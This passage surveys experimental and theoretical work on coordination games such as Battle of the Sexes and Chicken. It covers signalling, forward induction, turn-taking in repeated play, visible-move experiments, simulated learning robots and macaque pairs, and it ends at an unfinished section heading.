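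Vincent Crawford's 2007 model uses level-k reasoning to explain two-sided talk differently. Players start by assuming that a speaker tells the truth and a listener believes it, then reason a few steps from there. Coordination then depends little on how far apart the players' preferences are, whereas in Farrell's model it falls sharply as they diverge. In Crawford's model, players reach agreements because one finds the other credible and goes along, or finds the other gullible and holds firm, but never because they truly share an understanding. Experiments that varied the payoffs while keeping the messages the same would help to decide between the models.

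### Moving first

Players can coordinate through actions instead of words. If the man buys a ticket to the fight and the woman sees him do it, she gets 2 by joining him and 0 by going to the ballet. He knows this, so whoever moves first, in view of the other, gets their favourite event.

If he buys his ticket first but she cannot see which one, a standard matrix would be the same as if they had chosen at the same moment. But both know who went first, which distinguishes two players in otherwise identical positions. If each expects the first mover to insist, the first mover should insist and the second should yield. The order of moves is a cue about roles, and it would work for the exes as well as the couple.

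People seem to see an advantage in going first even when doing so does not commit them to anything. Brandts, Cabrales and Charness found this among participants in an experiment on whether an established firm can keep out a rival by investing in capacity.

### Giving up a safe alternative

A player can also send a message by turning something down. In the game described earlier, player 1 can take a certain 2 or enter a Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 3 and 1. Forward induction means working out what a player intends from what they have already given up. Entering and then yielding would give player 1 at most 1, which is less than staying out. By this reasoning, player 2 expects player 1 to insist after entering, and so yields. Player 1 foresees this and enters.

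Player 1 gets the better outcome by having the alternative, without using it. The argument only works if the alternative is worth more than 1 and less than 3. If it were worth 0.5, player 1 might enter and then yield, so player 2 could not infer player 1's next move from the decision to enter.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, found that offering one player an outside option changed how people played, but they found only limited support for forward induction. Part of the effect came from only one player having the option, which made that player stand out and created a focal point. An option worth too little for forward induction to apply helps separate the two explanations, because it still singles out one player.

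The evidence from other games is mixed. Brandts and his co-authors found that forward induction affected most of their participants. In *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, Balkenborg and Nagel (2015) built a game in which forward induction points to one equilibrium while another is both focal and risk-dominant. Their data fitted the second equilibrium much better. They think that fairness and limited reasoning both matter. Forward induction requires player 2 to infer what player 1 must have been thinking and accept the worse outcome on that basis, and player 2 may miss the inference or resent it. Forward induction may work best when the player who gives up the alternative already has some other claim to go first.

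### Following a recommendation

A third party can also suggest what the players should do. John Van Huyck, Ann Gillette and Raymond Battalio announced a suggested equilibrium to both players, who were free to ignore it. According to Crawford's survey, players coordinated 40% of the time without a suggestion and 98% of the time when the experimenters suggested one of three equally good equilibria that treated the players alike. They coordinated only 16% of the time when the suggested equilibrium favoured one player, and between 17% and 25% of the time when it was worse for both players than the alternatives.

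People therefore judge a suggestion before they follow it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any public announcement is enough to coordinate players, since a player who expects the other to obey should obey too, even if the result is unfair. Presumably the players doubted that the disadvantaged player would obey, and that doubt was enough to make disobedience sensible for both.

A public coin toss may be easier to accept because, although its outcome also favours one player, both had the same chance of being that player. The 16% figure is for suggestions that were unfair from the start, so it does not measure how often the loser of a fair toss would refuse to go along.

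Trust matters even more when recommendations are private. Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma tested a scheme like Aumann's cards in Chicken, in which each player learns only their own instruction. Players were reluctant to follow some of the instructions when their partner was another person. They did follow them when playing against a computer program that always obeyed, even if another person received the program's earnings. Their reluctance therefore came more from doubt that their partner would obey than from dislike of unequal pay. John Duffy and Nick Feltovich also gave private recommendations in Chicken, and found that people followed them only if the scheme was a correlated equilibrium and paid better than the available Nash equilibria.

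The wording of a signal could also matter, because players who see a meaningless symbol must first learn whether it stands for the fight or the ballet. In theory wording should make no difference, since anything players can achieve with arbitrary signals they can also achieve with direct instructions. In *Coordination via correlation*, Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016) tested this in Battle of the Sexes by comparing messages that named an action with messages that had no prior meaning.

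### Which devices work, and for whom

These experiments used different games, so each rate is best compared with the rate for the same game without the device or without the conflict.

| Device | Comparison | Coordination with the device | Who gets the better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious label, payoffs of 5.1 and 5 | 64% with equal payoffs | 38% | Neither reliably |
| Two speakers, one round | 41% without messages | 55% | Either |
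| Two speakers, three rounds | 41% without messages | 63% | Either |
| One speaker | 41% without messages | 95% | The speaker |
| Even-handed suggestion | 40% without a suggestion | 98% | Both do equally well |
| Suggestion that favours one player | 40% without a suggestion | 16% | Rarely anyone |

Letting one player speak almost always produces coordination, while an obvious label fails, even though both point to an outcome that one player likes less. The results differ because of what each player has to guess. When the man says he is going to the fight, the woman has good reason to think he will be there, and he knows that she has heard him. With a label, each player has to guess whether the other will follow it or their own preference. A third party's unfair suggestion creates the same doubt, because neither player has said that they will follow it.

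The drawback of using one speaker is that somebody has to choose the speaker. Charness notes that this choice determines which equilibrium the players reach. Choosing the speaker is therefore itself a Battle of the Sexes, unless rank, custom or chance has already settled it.

Even so, the listener can do better than if both players spoke. Suppose the coordination rates in the experiments also applied with payoffs of 3 and 2. With one speaker, the speaker would expect about 2.85 and the listener 1.9. If both spoke for three rounds, each would expect about 1.6, so both would do better if one of them kept quiet. With payoffs of 3 and 1, the listener would expect only 0.95, compared with 1.26 when both speak. The listener then has a reason to speak, although the pair will fail to coordinate more often.

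## Turn-taking in repeated play

Two people who meet repeatedly can use their past choices to settle who gives way, while strangers who meet once need a message, a cue or an outside suggestion. In each round of the games in this section, both players choose at the same time and then see each other's choice.

### What repetition adds

In a repeated game, a strategy can make each choice depend on what happened earlier, which allows many more equilibria. For example, any fixed schedule of fights and ballets is an equilibrium, because a partner who alone departs from it spends that evening apart. The couple could always go to the fight, always go to the ballet, alternate strictly, or repeat a cycle of two fights and a ballet. All four schedules are efficient, but only alternation divides the payoffs equally.

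Bad arrangements can also last. According to results called folk theorems, sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than they could guarantee alone. In this game, a player can guarantee 1.2 by insisting 40% of the time, so an equilibrium in which each partner averages only 1.3 is possible.

Repetition therefore gives the couple more equilibria to choose from. Luce and Raiffa guessed that players would settle on alternation "after some preliminary jockeying". Lau and Mui (2005), in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, formalized that guess as a precise strategy.

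Alternation is less attractive in Chicken. With Aumann's payoffs, drivers who take turns insisting average 4.5 each, while drivers who both yield get 6. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium of a single round, because a driver who insists while the other yields gets 7. In repeated play, the drivers can sustain it by threatening to play the mixed equilibrium, which gives each an average of 4.67, from then on if either insists. The threat works if each driver values a payoff in the next round at least 3/7 as much as the same payoff now.

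### The problem of the first turn

Players who agree to alternate still have to decide who goes first. If nothing distinguishes them, they have to randomise until one insists and the other yields, which gives them different roles from then on.

Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied this process for players with identical preferences, who can use their first success as a precedent. Suppose the exes' two coffee shops are equally good, and each ex gets 1 when they avoid each other and 0 otherwise. Each picks a shop at random until they go to different ones. After that, they can keep avoiding each other if each returns to the same shop or if they swap shops every day.

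Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, objects that the two rules, returning to the same shop and swapping, are equally good, so the exes have to coordinate on a rule. If one returns and the other swaps, they collide. Over two days, each ex can expect a payoff of 1.25 if they use the same rule and 0.75 if they use different ones. If each picks a rule at random, each can expect 1, the same as if they ignored the first day. Returning to the same shop may seem more natural in practice, but the payoffs would not be the reason.

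A conflict of interest removes the tie. Suppose the shops are worth 3 and 2 again, and the exes visit them twice. If they plan to repeat their first success, whoever gets the better shop on the first day gets 6 in total and the other gets 4. Each then goes to the better shop 63% of the time on the first day, and they avoid each other 47% of the time. If they plan to swap, each gets 5 whoever gets the better shop first, so neither has a reason to fight over the first day. Each goes to the better shop half the time, and they avoid each other half the time. Over the two days, each expects 3.10 with the swapping rule and 2.97 with the repeating rule.

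Bhaskar (2000) generalises this result in *Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games*, showing that if identical players have to use the same strategy, their most efficient equilibria are egalitarian. The argument doesn't assume that anyone cares about fairness. In *Symmetric Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Resource Allocation*, Cigler and Faltings (2014) extend the approach, in which players randomise first and then follow a convention, to many agents sharing several identical resources.

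### Lau and Mui's strategy

Lau and Mui's strategy has three parts:

1. Insist with probability *p* in every round until one player insists and the other yields.
2. After that first success, do whatever the other player did in the previous round, so that the roles alternate.
3. If anyone breaks the pattern, play the mixed equilibrium of the single-round game from then on.

To find *p*, let δ be the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It can represent impatience or the chance that there will be another round. Let *H* be the average payoff per round, with later rounds discounted, for the player who insists in the first success, and *L* the average for the player who yields. Since the players alternate from then on,

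*H* = (*a* + δ*b*)/(1 + δ) and *L* = (*b* + δ*a*)/(1 + δ).

Let *V* be the average payoff that a player expects before the first success. If a round fails, the player gets nothing now and faces the same situation one round later, which is worth δ*V*. Each player is willing to randomise only if insisting and yielding are equally good:

*p*δ*V* + (1 − *p*)*H* = *pL* + (1 − *p*)δ*V*.

Both sides also equal *V*. Rearranging gives the odds of insisting:

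*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*H* − δ*V*)/(*L* − δ*V*).

With payoffs of 3 and 2 and δ = 0.9, *H* is 2.53 and *L* is 2.47, so going first adds only about 0.05 per round. Each player insists 53% of the time before the first success, compared with 60% in a single round. *V* is 2.27.

The chance of success in any round is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the average wait, counting the successful round, is 1/[2*p*(1 − *p*)] rounds. If each player insists half the time, they succeed half the time and wait 2 rounds on average. If they insist 60% of the time, as they would in a single round, they succeed 48% of the time and wait about 2.08 rounds. The difference is small because the payoffs, 3 and 2, are close. With payoffs of 10 and 1, players who used the single-round probabilities would wait about 6 rounds, while players who expect to alternate wait about 2.1 when δ is 0.9.

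The next table uses Lau and Mui's results to show the effects of patience and of the gap between *a* and *b*. The last three columns give each player's expected payoff as a share of (*a* + *b*)/2, the highest average payoff that both players can reach.

| *a*, *b* | Insists: single round | Insists: δ = 0.5 | Insists: δ = 0.9 | Payoff: single round | Payoff: δ = 0.5 | Payoff: δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
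| 3, 2 | 60% | 55% | 53% | 48% | 66% | 91% |
| 4, 1 | 80% | 65% | 58% | 32% | 63% | 90% |
| 10, 1 | 91% | 69% | 61% | 17% | 60% | 90% |

A large gap between *a* and *b* does a lot of harm in a single round, but patient players who expect to alternate lose little from it, because whoever yields first gets the better outcome in the next round.

Lau and Mui also show that short turns are better than long ones. If each turn lasts several rounds, going first is worth more, so players insist on their preferred outcome more often and take longer to coordinate for the first time. In the extreme case, they repeat the first outcome they coordinate on forever. The next table compares this case with alternation for payoffs of 3 and 2.

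| After the first success | δ | Each insists | Average wait | Each expects per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 0.9 | 53% | 2.0 rounds | 2.27 |
| Alternate | 0.99 | 53% | 2.0 rounds | 2.48 |
| Repeat | 0.9 | 84% | 3.7 rounds | 1.96 |
| Repeat | 0.99 | 98% | 26 rounds | 2.00 |

If players keep repeating the first outcome they coordinate on, more patient players hold out longer, because the winner keeps the better outcome for good. Each player then expects a payoff of about 2, the same as from giving in at the start. Players in Farrell's model reach the same limiting payoff when they have unlimited rounds of talk.

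### What keeps the pattern going

A player who insists out of turn loses that evening's payoff, so the couple can keep alternating however impatient they are. The third part of the strategy adds a further loss. With δ at 0.9, keeping to the pattern on the woman's turn is worth 2.47 per round to the man. Breaking it gives him nothing that evening and 1.2 per round afterwards, equivalent to 1.08 per round overall. A milder response, in which the couple randomise again until they next coordinate, is also enough to deter him. He would break the pattern only if he hoped the woman would give up her turns altogether.

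The same is true of alternation in Chicken, where a driver who insists out of turn crashes and gets 0 instead of 2. But players need patience in a related game about two fishing spots, one much better than the other. If two fishers choose the same spot, they split its catch, so a fisher whose turn it is to take the bad spot can do better that day by going to the good one. Lau and Mui (2011) extend their strategy to Chicken, this fishing game and a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*.

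### How often people take turns

Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, ran experiments with students at the California Institute of Technology. In the two-player sessions, 62 students each played ten matches with randomly chosen, anonymous partners. The player who insisted successfully got 30 points and the one who yielded got 10, except in one session, where yielding earned 1. Matches lasted 20 rounds in some sessions, while in the others a dice roll after each round ended the match with probability 1/12.

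Most pairs took turns. Of those that first coordinated before the final round, 81% alternated perfectly from then until the end of the match, and 89% were alternating when it ended. Players coordinated in 93% of the rounds that followed a first success. Alternation was just as common in the session where yielding earned only 1 point, with 91% of pairs alternating perfectly.

People were less predictable before their first success. They insisted between 49% and 73% of the time, depending on the session. The lowest rate came from the session with payoffs of 30 and 1, where the equilibrium rate was about 63%. Kuzmics and his co-authors suggest that some players yielded because they expected their partners to insist.

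*Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game* (Cason, Lau and Mui, 2012) reports an experiment on the fishing game with 192 students in Hong Kong. Each student played seven matches, each with a new partner, and after every round the match had a 90% chance of continuing. The good and bad spots were worth 98 and 42 in the low-conflict version and 120 and 20 in the high-conflict one. In both versions, a player gets more in a single round by choosing the good spot whatever the other does, so the game is not Battle of the Sexes, but turn-taking again gives the highest joint payoff.

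In matches longer than four rounds, 40% of low-conflict pairs and 19% of high-conflict pairs took turns. Players in the other pairs chose the good spot 93% of the time. Pairs that had started taking turns stopped in only 9 of 664 matches.

In *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, Romero and Zhang (2018) returned to Battle of the Sexes with unequal stakes. They had 144 students in Arizona play five matches of 67 to 142 rounds, each with a different partner. When the players coordinated, one got points and the other got none. The disadvantaged player got 10 points from their favourite outcome, while the advantaged player got between 10 and 50 from theirs, depending on the match. Each player lost a point when they failed to coordinate.

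The table compares the three experiments. The first row covers pairs that coordinated at least once before the last round, and the fishing results cover matches longer than four rounds.

| Experiment | Pairs that took turns | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Kuzmics and colleagues, equal stakes | 89% by the end | Not alternating at the end |
| Romero and Zhang, unequal stakes | 23% in equal numbers, 18% in unequal numbers to equalise earnings | 10% kept to one outcome, 49% settled on neither |
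| Cason and colleagues, low-conflict fishing | 40% | Mostly both at the good spot |
| Cason and colleagues, high-conflict fishing | 19% | Mostly both at the good spot |

Unequal stakes probably account for part of the difference between the first two rows. In Romero and Zhang's first match, when nobody had experience, pairs with equal stakes were at least twice as likely to settle on one of the turn-taking patterns as pairs in which one player stood to gain five times as much as the other. The two experiments also differed in their payoffs, match lengths and ways of counting success, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the stakes.

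### Competing ideas of fairness

When both players have the same payoffs, alternation gives them equal turns and equal earnings. If one player's favourite is worth 20 points and the other's is worth 10, they have to choose between equal turns and equal earnings. Alternating gives them averages of 10 and 5 points per round, while giving the disadvantaged player two turns for every one of the other's gives both an average of 6.67. Always choosing the advantaged player's favourite produces the highest total but leaves the other player with nothing.

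Players tended to prefer the rule that favoured them. Advantaged players were more likely to propose equal turns, and disadvantaged players were more likely to hold out for equal earnings. In one match with stakes of 20 and 10, one player kept alternating while the other, whose stated aim was to "make everyone earn equal money", insisted on two turns out of three. Neither gave in, and they averaged 4.5 points each, less than either would have earned under either rule.

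Some pairs resolved the conflict. In another match, two players began alternating within three rounds, but the disadvantaged player broke the pattern. Both players then held out for several rounds and lost points until the advantaged player began to yield, and they eventually settled on equal earnings.

Few pairs seem to have aimed for the highest total payoff. About 5% settled on always playing the advantaged player's favourite, which gives the highest total, and another 5% on always playing the other player's favourite, which gives the lowest total of any coordinated pattern. If pairs had been aiming for efficiency, the first pattern should have been much more common. More likely, one player in these pairs refused to yield and the other gave up.

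Players' earlier matches also affected which rule they chose. Romero and Zhang started half the groups with equal stakes and gradually increased the gap, and did the reverse with the other half. In the groups that started with equal stakes, 34% of the matches with unequal stakes ended in equal turns and 14% in equal earnings. In the other groups, the figures were 12% and 22%. Players who had learned to alternate when the stakes were equal often kept doing so when it no longer gave equal earnings.

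### Complicated patterns

Alternation may also be popular because it is simple. Theorists often measure a strategy's complexity by the number of states it needs, where a state is everything the player must remember to choose the next move. Always insisting needs one state. Alternation needs two, one for each turn, plus a third for randomising before the first success. Kuzmics and his co-authors prove that a symmetric strategy needs at least three states to be nearly efficient for patient players.

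Alternation always leaves the player who goes first slightly ahead, so it isn't quite the most equal pattern. The players could instead give each turn to whoever has the lower discounted total so far. As δ approaches 1, this leads to the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins fight, ballet, ballet, fight, ballet, fight, fight, ballet and never settles into a repeating cycle. For very patient players, it divides payoffs more equally than any repeating cycle, but no strategy with a finite number of states can produce it. Kuzmics and his co-authors tried to encourage this kind of play in one session by showing players the difference between their total earnings, but 74% of pairs still alternated perfectly.

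Harder patterns cause more failures. In the same experiments, groups of three had to divide three different prizes, and all got nothing if any two claimed the same one. After their first success, 3% of groups rotated the prizes perfectly when players saw only their own payoffs, compared with 30% when they could also see each other's choices from that point on. But players can still manage a complex pattern if they want it enough. Equalising earnings in Romero and Zhang's game takes a cycle of three to six rounds, and 18% of pairs with unequal stakes managed it.

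### The cost of teaching a partner

A player who wants to alternate may have to show a partner how. In the fishing game, this means taking the bad spot first and hoping the partner will take it next. In the typical successful pair, one player took the bad spot in the first round and the other took it in the second.

A player who tries to teach a partner to take turns by choosing the bad spot loses 7 points in the low-conflict version if the partner stays at the good spot, compared with 40 in the high-conflict version. Cason and his co-authors calculated how often such attempts had to succeed to yield more points than both players always choosing the good spot.

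| Version | Success rate needed | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low conflict | 4% | 48% |
| High conflict | 51% | 32% |

Teaching was easily profitable in the first version but lost money on average in the second. Experience with turn-taking made it more common in both. When neither player had taken turns in an earlier match, 20% of low-conflict pairs and 7% of high-conflict pairs did so, compared with all pairs in which both players had. The experimenters did not choose who gained experience, so some of that effect may reflect the kind of people who take turns rather than what they learned.

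In Battle of the Sexes, a woman whose partner always insists on the fight can try to teach him to alternate by claiming turns of her own. She gets 2 each evening she joins him, but 0 if she claims a turn and he still goes to the fight. If he starts alternating, she gets 3 on each of her evenings, a gain of 1, so she needs two successful turns to make up for each refused one. If the payoffs are 10 and 1 instead of 3 and 2, she loses only 1 on a refused turn and gains 9 on a successful one. A larger gap between the payoffs therefore makes it more worthwhile for her to hold out, although it also gives the man more to lose by sharing.

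### The approach of the final round

The fishing game is one of the repeated games in which cooperation collapses if everyone knows when the last round will be. Both players would choose the good spot in the last round whatever had happened before, so neither could use that round to reward or punish the other for what they did in the second-to-last round. The same argument then applies to every earlier round.

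A known last round doesn't make turn-taking break down in Battle of the Sexes, because going to the agreed event is each partner's best response even then. The number of rounds left only affects how hard the players should compete for the first turn. If an even number remain, counting the current one, each player will get the same number of turns whoever goes first, so they should insist on their preferred event half the time. They should insist more often when an odd number remain, because whoever goes first gets an extra turn. In the 20-round matches with payoffs of 30 and 10 and no discounting, the equilibrium rate switches between 50% and about 62% for most of the match, then reaches 75% in the last round. Players in that session showed no sign of following this pattern. They insisted 59% of the time both overall and in the rounds where the equilibrium rate was 50%.

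A known ending weakens the case for teaching a partner to take turns. With payoffs of 3 and 2, a woman whose partner always insists on the fight needs two successful turns to make up for one he refuses. If only three evenings remain and he refuses the first, alternating over the last two gives her at most one turn, so she would have done better to go to the fight every time.

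## Pairs who can see each other's moves: people, monkeys and simulated robots

Two people who meet at a doorway watch each other and adjust as they go. Players in the repeated games of the last section could not do this, because they learned each other's choice only after each round was over.

Seeing a partner's moves can greatly affect cooperation. Hawkins and Goldstone describe an experiment in which the economists Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea let people playing a Prisoner's Dilemma switch between cooperating and betraying at any moment, with payoffs building up continuously. The median rate of cooperation was 90%, compared with 50% when the same period was split into eight rounds and close to zero when people played only once. Both players in that game prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal, whereas the exes disagree about which of their two good outcomes is better.

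### The exes on a screen

To test the Battle of the Exes with visible moves, Hawkins and Goldstone recruited 568 people online and matched them into 284 pairs. They left out pairs in which someone quit early or stopped responding, and analysed the remaining 223.

Each player steered a triangle across a screen. The triangles started on opposite sides, at the same distance from a target at the top and a target at the bottom. One target paid 1 cent. The other paid 2 cents in the low-stakes version and 4 cents in the high-stakes version, and the computer chose at random each round which target paid more. The first player to reach a target got its value, and the other player automatically got the value of the other target. But if both players were inside a ring around the target at that moment, the round was a tie and neither got anything.

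In the hidden version, each player picked a target without seeing the other's choice, and the triangles then travelled there and could not turn back. In the visible version, players could change direction at any time and saw each other do so. Pairs played 60 rounds at low stakes or 50 at high stakes.

Hawkins and Goldstone scored each pair on efficiency, fairness and stability. Let *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ be the two players' total earnings over *T* rounds, *h*₁ and *h*₂ the number of rounds in which each got the better prize, and *xₜ* the outcome of round *t*. Then

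efficiency = (*ρ*₁ + *ρ*₂) / [*T*(*a* + *b*)],

fairness = min(*h*₁, *h*₂) / max(*h*₁, *h*₂),

surprisal = the average of −log *P*(*xₜ* | *xₜ*₋₁).

A round without a tie always gives the pair a total of *a* + *b*, so efficiency here is the share of rounds without a tie. *P* is the probability of an outcome given the previous one. Lower surprisal means more stable play.

| Version | Efficiency | Fairness | Surprisal |
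|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, hidden | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Low stakes, visible | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| High stakes, hidden | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| High stakes, visible | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Seeing each other's moves reduced the number of ties from about 18 in 60 rounds to about 10. Even pairs who couldn't see each other's moves did much better than chance. Two players who tossed separate coins would have an efficiency of 0.5, and players in the mixed equilibrium would have 0.44 at low stakes and 0.32 at high stakes.

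The average fairness score in each of the four versions is lower than random play would produce. Over 50 or 60 rounds, two players tossing coins would score about 0.75, because each would get the better prize about equally often. Papadopoulos and colleagues complain that studies of this game do not consistently report what random play would achieve, and the fairness scores are hard to interpret without that baseline. An average of 0.69 could come from pairs who share roughly equally by luck, or from a mixture of pairs who take turns and pairs in which one player dominates. The scores of Hawkins and Goldstone's pairs tended to form two clusters, which suggests a mixture.

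Stakes had no detectable effect on efficiency, but they had a large effect on stability when moves were visible. High-stakes pairs who could see each other's moves were the most predictable of the four groups, and low-stakes pairs who could see them were the least. When moves were hidden, stakes had no significant effect on stability.

Hidden pairs were also more likely than visible pairs to settle on a convention that uses the random placement of the prizes. One player always goes to the top target and the other to the bottom one, so the placement determines who gets which prize. This suits players who cannot react to each other, because each knows where to go before the round begins.

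### Giving way in the middle of a round

To explain the difference in stability, Hawkins and Goldstone looked at how players moved during each visible round. Both players often headed for the better prize until one turned away and settled for the lesser one. The peel-off time is the fraction of the round that passes before one player turns away. It is 0 if the players head for different targets from the start and 1 if neither gives way. A pair with a working convention should have peel-off times near 0, whether the convention is taking turns, keeping to fixed places or always letting the same player win.

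At first, players in high-stakes pairs peeled off later than those in low-stakes pairs, so they were competing harder for the better prize. About a fifth of the way through the session this reversed, and high-stakes pairs had less conflict from then on. Low-stakes pairs kept settling each round as it came, and their conflict rose again in the last few rounds.

Hawkins and Goldstone call their explanation social canalization, after an idea from biology. An animal that can adapt well during its lifetime is under less pressure to evolve a fixed trait that does the same job. Similarly, players who can avoid most ties by reacting to each other have less need for a rule that carries over from round to round. This would explain why low-stakes pairs were less stable when they could see each other than when they could not.

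They explain the high-stakes pairs by analogy with a related process, genetic assimilation. In a classic experiment, biologists exposed fruit fly embryos to ether, which made some of them grow a second thorax, and bred from the flies that did. Within 20 generations, some flies grew one without any ether, so a response to the environment had become an inherited trait. Similarly, a pair may first settle who gives way through a contest on the screen, then repeat the result until they no longer need the contest. When contests are costly, the pair has more reason to replace them with a rule.

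The account fits the peel-off times, but Hawkins and Goldstone proposed it after seeing the results. It also fits their experiment better than their example of driving. They raised the stakes by making the better prize larger, while a tie still paid nothing and the lesser prize still paid 1 cent. A player who gave way to avoid a tie therefore gained 1 cent in either version, but could win more by holding out when the stakes were high. On the road, the stakes are high because a crash is terrible for both drivers. An experiment that kept the prizes fixed and fined both players for a tie would test more directly why people have firm rules for driving and none for walking through a market.

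### Reflexes and learning in simulated robots

Hawkins and Goldstone's account involves two processes, one within a round and one across rounds. In *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions*, Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020) built both processes into simulated robots and had pairs of them play the same four versions of the game.

The first process is a set of reflexes. Each robot has two wheels, and sensors on its left and right that respond more strongly the closer something is. To approach a prize, the robot sets its wheel speeds to

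left wheel = *f* + *s*(right) − *s*(left), right wheel = *f* + *s*(left) − *s*(right),

where *f* is a constant forward speed and *s* is the signal from the sensor on each side. If the prize is to the right, the left wheel speeds up and the robot turns right, towards it. The sensors that detect the other robot have the opposite wiring, so the robot turns away from it.

The second process is reinforcement learning, in which an agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more than expected. Its only input at the start of a round is whether the robot got the better prize, got the lesser prize or tied in the previous round. The robot then takes one of three actions: head for the better prize, head for the lesser prize, or let the reflexes alone guide it. Heading for one prize switches off the attraction to the other.

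After each round, the robot calculates how much better things went than expected:

*e* = *r* + 0.4*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

where *r* is the reward, *s* is the outcome of the previous round, *s*′ is the outcome of this one, and *V* is the robot's running estimate of how much reward follows each outcome. It adds 0.45*e* to a score *C* for the action it took after outcome *s*, without letting the score fall below zero. The next time the same outcome comes up, it chooses each action with probability

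*P*(action) = (*C* for that action + 1) / (the sum of all three *C* scores + 3).

For example, suppose all the estimates and scores start at zero, so each action has a probability of 1/3. If the robot heads for the better prize and gets 2, the score for that action rises to 0.9 and its probability to 1.9/3.9, or 49%. If the prize is 4, the probability rises to 58%. Two robots take turns once each has learned to head for the lesser prize after getting the better one, and vice versa.

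In the hidden version, the robots' reflexes were of no use, so the robots relied on learning alone. The table gives the model's results, with the human results from Hawkins and Goldstone in brackets.

| Version | Efficiency | Fairness | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, hidden | 0.45 (0.70) | 0.61 (0.62) | 1.18 (0.61) |
| Low stakes, visible | 0.86 (0.84) | 0.69 (0.69) | 1.17 (0.71) |
| High stakes, hidden | 0.46 (0.69) | 0.50 (0.51) | 1.16 (0.62) |
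| High stakes, visible | 0.88 (0.84) | 0.68 (0.69) | 1.09 (0.56) |

When moves were visible, the robots were about as efficient as people and shared the better prize about as evenly. When moves were hidden, their efficiency fell to 0.46, lower than if each had chosen by tossing a coin. Two players would get the same score if each independently went for the better prize about 64% of the time. People who couldn't see each other's moves learned to avoid each other in 70% of rounds.

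The robots were also much less predictable than people in every version. Some pairs settled into turn-taking or into one robot always winning, most often at high stakes with visible moves, but the typical pair avoided ties without forming a convention. The model also does not reproduce an interesting human result, that visible moves made low-stakes play less stable. This mismatch is easy to overlook because Freire and colleagues give the human surprisal for that version as 0.61, while the original paper gives 0.71.

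The good results with visible moves also need some discounting. Freire and colleagues searched for the learning settings that best fitted the human data, so the match is not an independent prediction. They also gave the robots a reflex to avoid each other, which suits this game but would do harm in Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to end up together. For that game, they suggest replacing the reflex with an attraction.

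Still, the model shows that the two processes can achieve more together than separately. At high stakes, robots with only the reflexes or only the learning had an efficiency of 0.46, while robots with both reached 0.88. Although the reflex-only robots could not learn, their fairness scores were 0.71 and 0.74, close to what coin-tossers would get.

Freire and colleagues also varied the ratio of the prizes from 1:1 to 32:1. The larger the ratio, the more often the robots chose a prize at the start instead of relying on their reflexes during the round. The researchers take this as support for the idea that high stakes encourage conventions, and predict that people will form conventions faster as the gap between the prizes grows. However, in this model a larger prize also makes each learning step larger, as the example above shows. Counting the same prizes in tenths of a cent would therefore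 speed up the robots' learning without changing the game.

Freire and colleagues say that people can grasp turn-taking as a general idea, while their robots have to learn what to do after each outcome separately. The robots also don't represent what the other robot is trying to do. In *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners*, Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2019) found that simple learners without reflexes kept switching targets endlessly in the visible version, which delayed the decision. These learners took turns more readily if falling behind the other player reduced the value of their reward. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention newer agents that remember past episodes, whose designers again tried to match the agents' scores to those of humans.

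### Face to face across a transparent screen

In *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies in a transparent decision game*, Moeller, Unakafov and colleagues (2023) seated two people or two rhesus macaques on either side of a transparent touchscreen, so that each could see the other's face and hands. In each round, a red and a blue target appeared, one on the left and one on the right at random, and each player touched one. Before playing together, each player practised alone and learned to prefer one colour, which earned a reward twice as large as the other. One partner learned to prefer red and the other blue.

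Player A prefers red and player B prefers blue:

| | B: red | B: blue |
|---|---|---|
| **A: red** | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A: blue** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

This is the Hero form of Battle of the Sexes. If both players insist, each gets 2. If one gives way, that player gets 3 and the partner gets 4. Each unit was worth 1.5 euro cents to a person and about 0.14 ml of liquid to a monkey. The experimenters told people only that their reward would depend on both players' choices, so they had to work out the payoffs from experience, as the monkeys did.

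| What the pair settled on | Human pairs | Macaque pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns between the colours | 10 | 0 |
| Always the same colour | 5 | 5 |
| Always the same side | 0 | 4 |
| Each keeping to their own colour | 2 | 0 |
| Something else | 2 | 0 |

Taking turns makes the two players' shares equal, but it earns the pair no more than always choosing the same colour, since every match pays 7 in total. Afterwards, 14 of the 20 people in turn-taking pairs could describe the payoffs, compared with 1 of the other 18. Understanding the payoffs may have led people to take turns, but turn-taking also lets players see both good outcomes, so it may instead have helped them understand the payoffs.

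Kuzmics and his co-authors found a much higher rate of turn-taking among students who could not see each other move. People therefore don't need to see each other's moves to take turns, and having to guess the payoffs probably kept many of Moeller's pairs from doing so. Moeller and colleagues did not test people with their hands hidden, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the transparent screen helped.

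The macaques, six males tested in nine pairs, also coordinated well. By their late sessions, every pair earned more than random choices would have given them. Four pairs always touched the same side, which gave both animals equal shares because the colours changed sides at random. Hawkins and Goldstone saw the same convention among people who couldn't see each other's moves. Moeller and colleagues doubt that the monkeys were aiming for fairness, since touching the same side every time also takes little effort. The other five pairs settled on a colour, which was always the favourite of the animal that moved faster.

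### Teaching monkeys to follow

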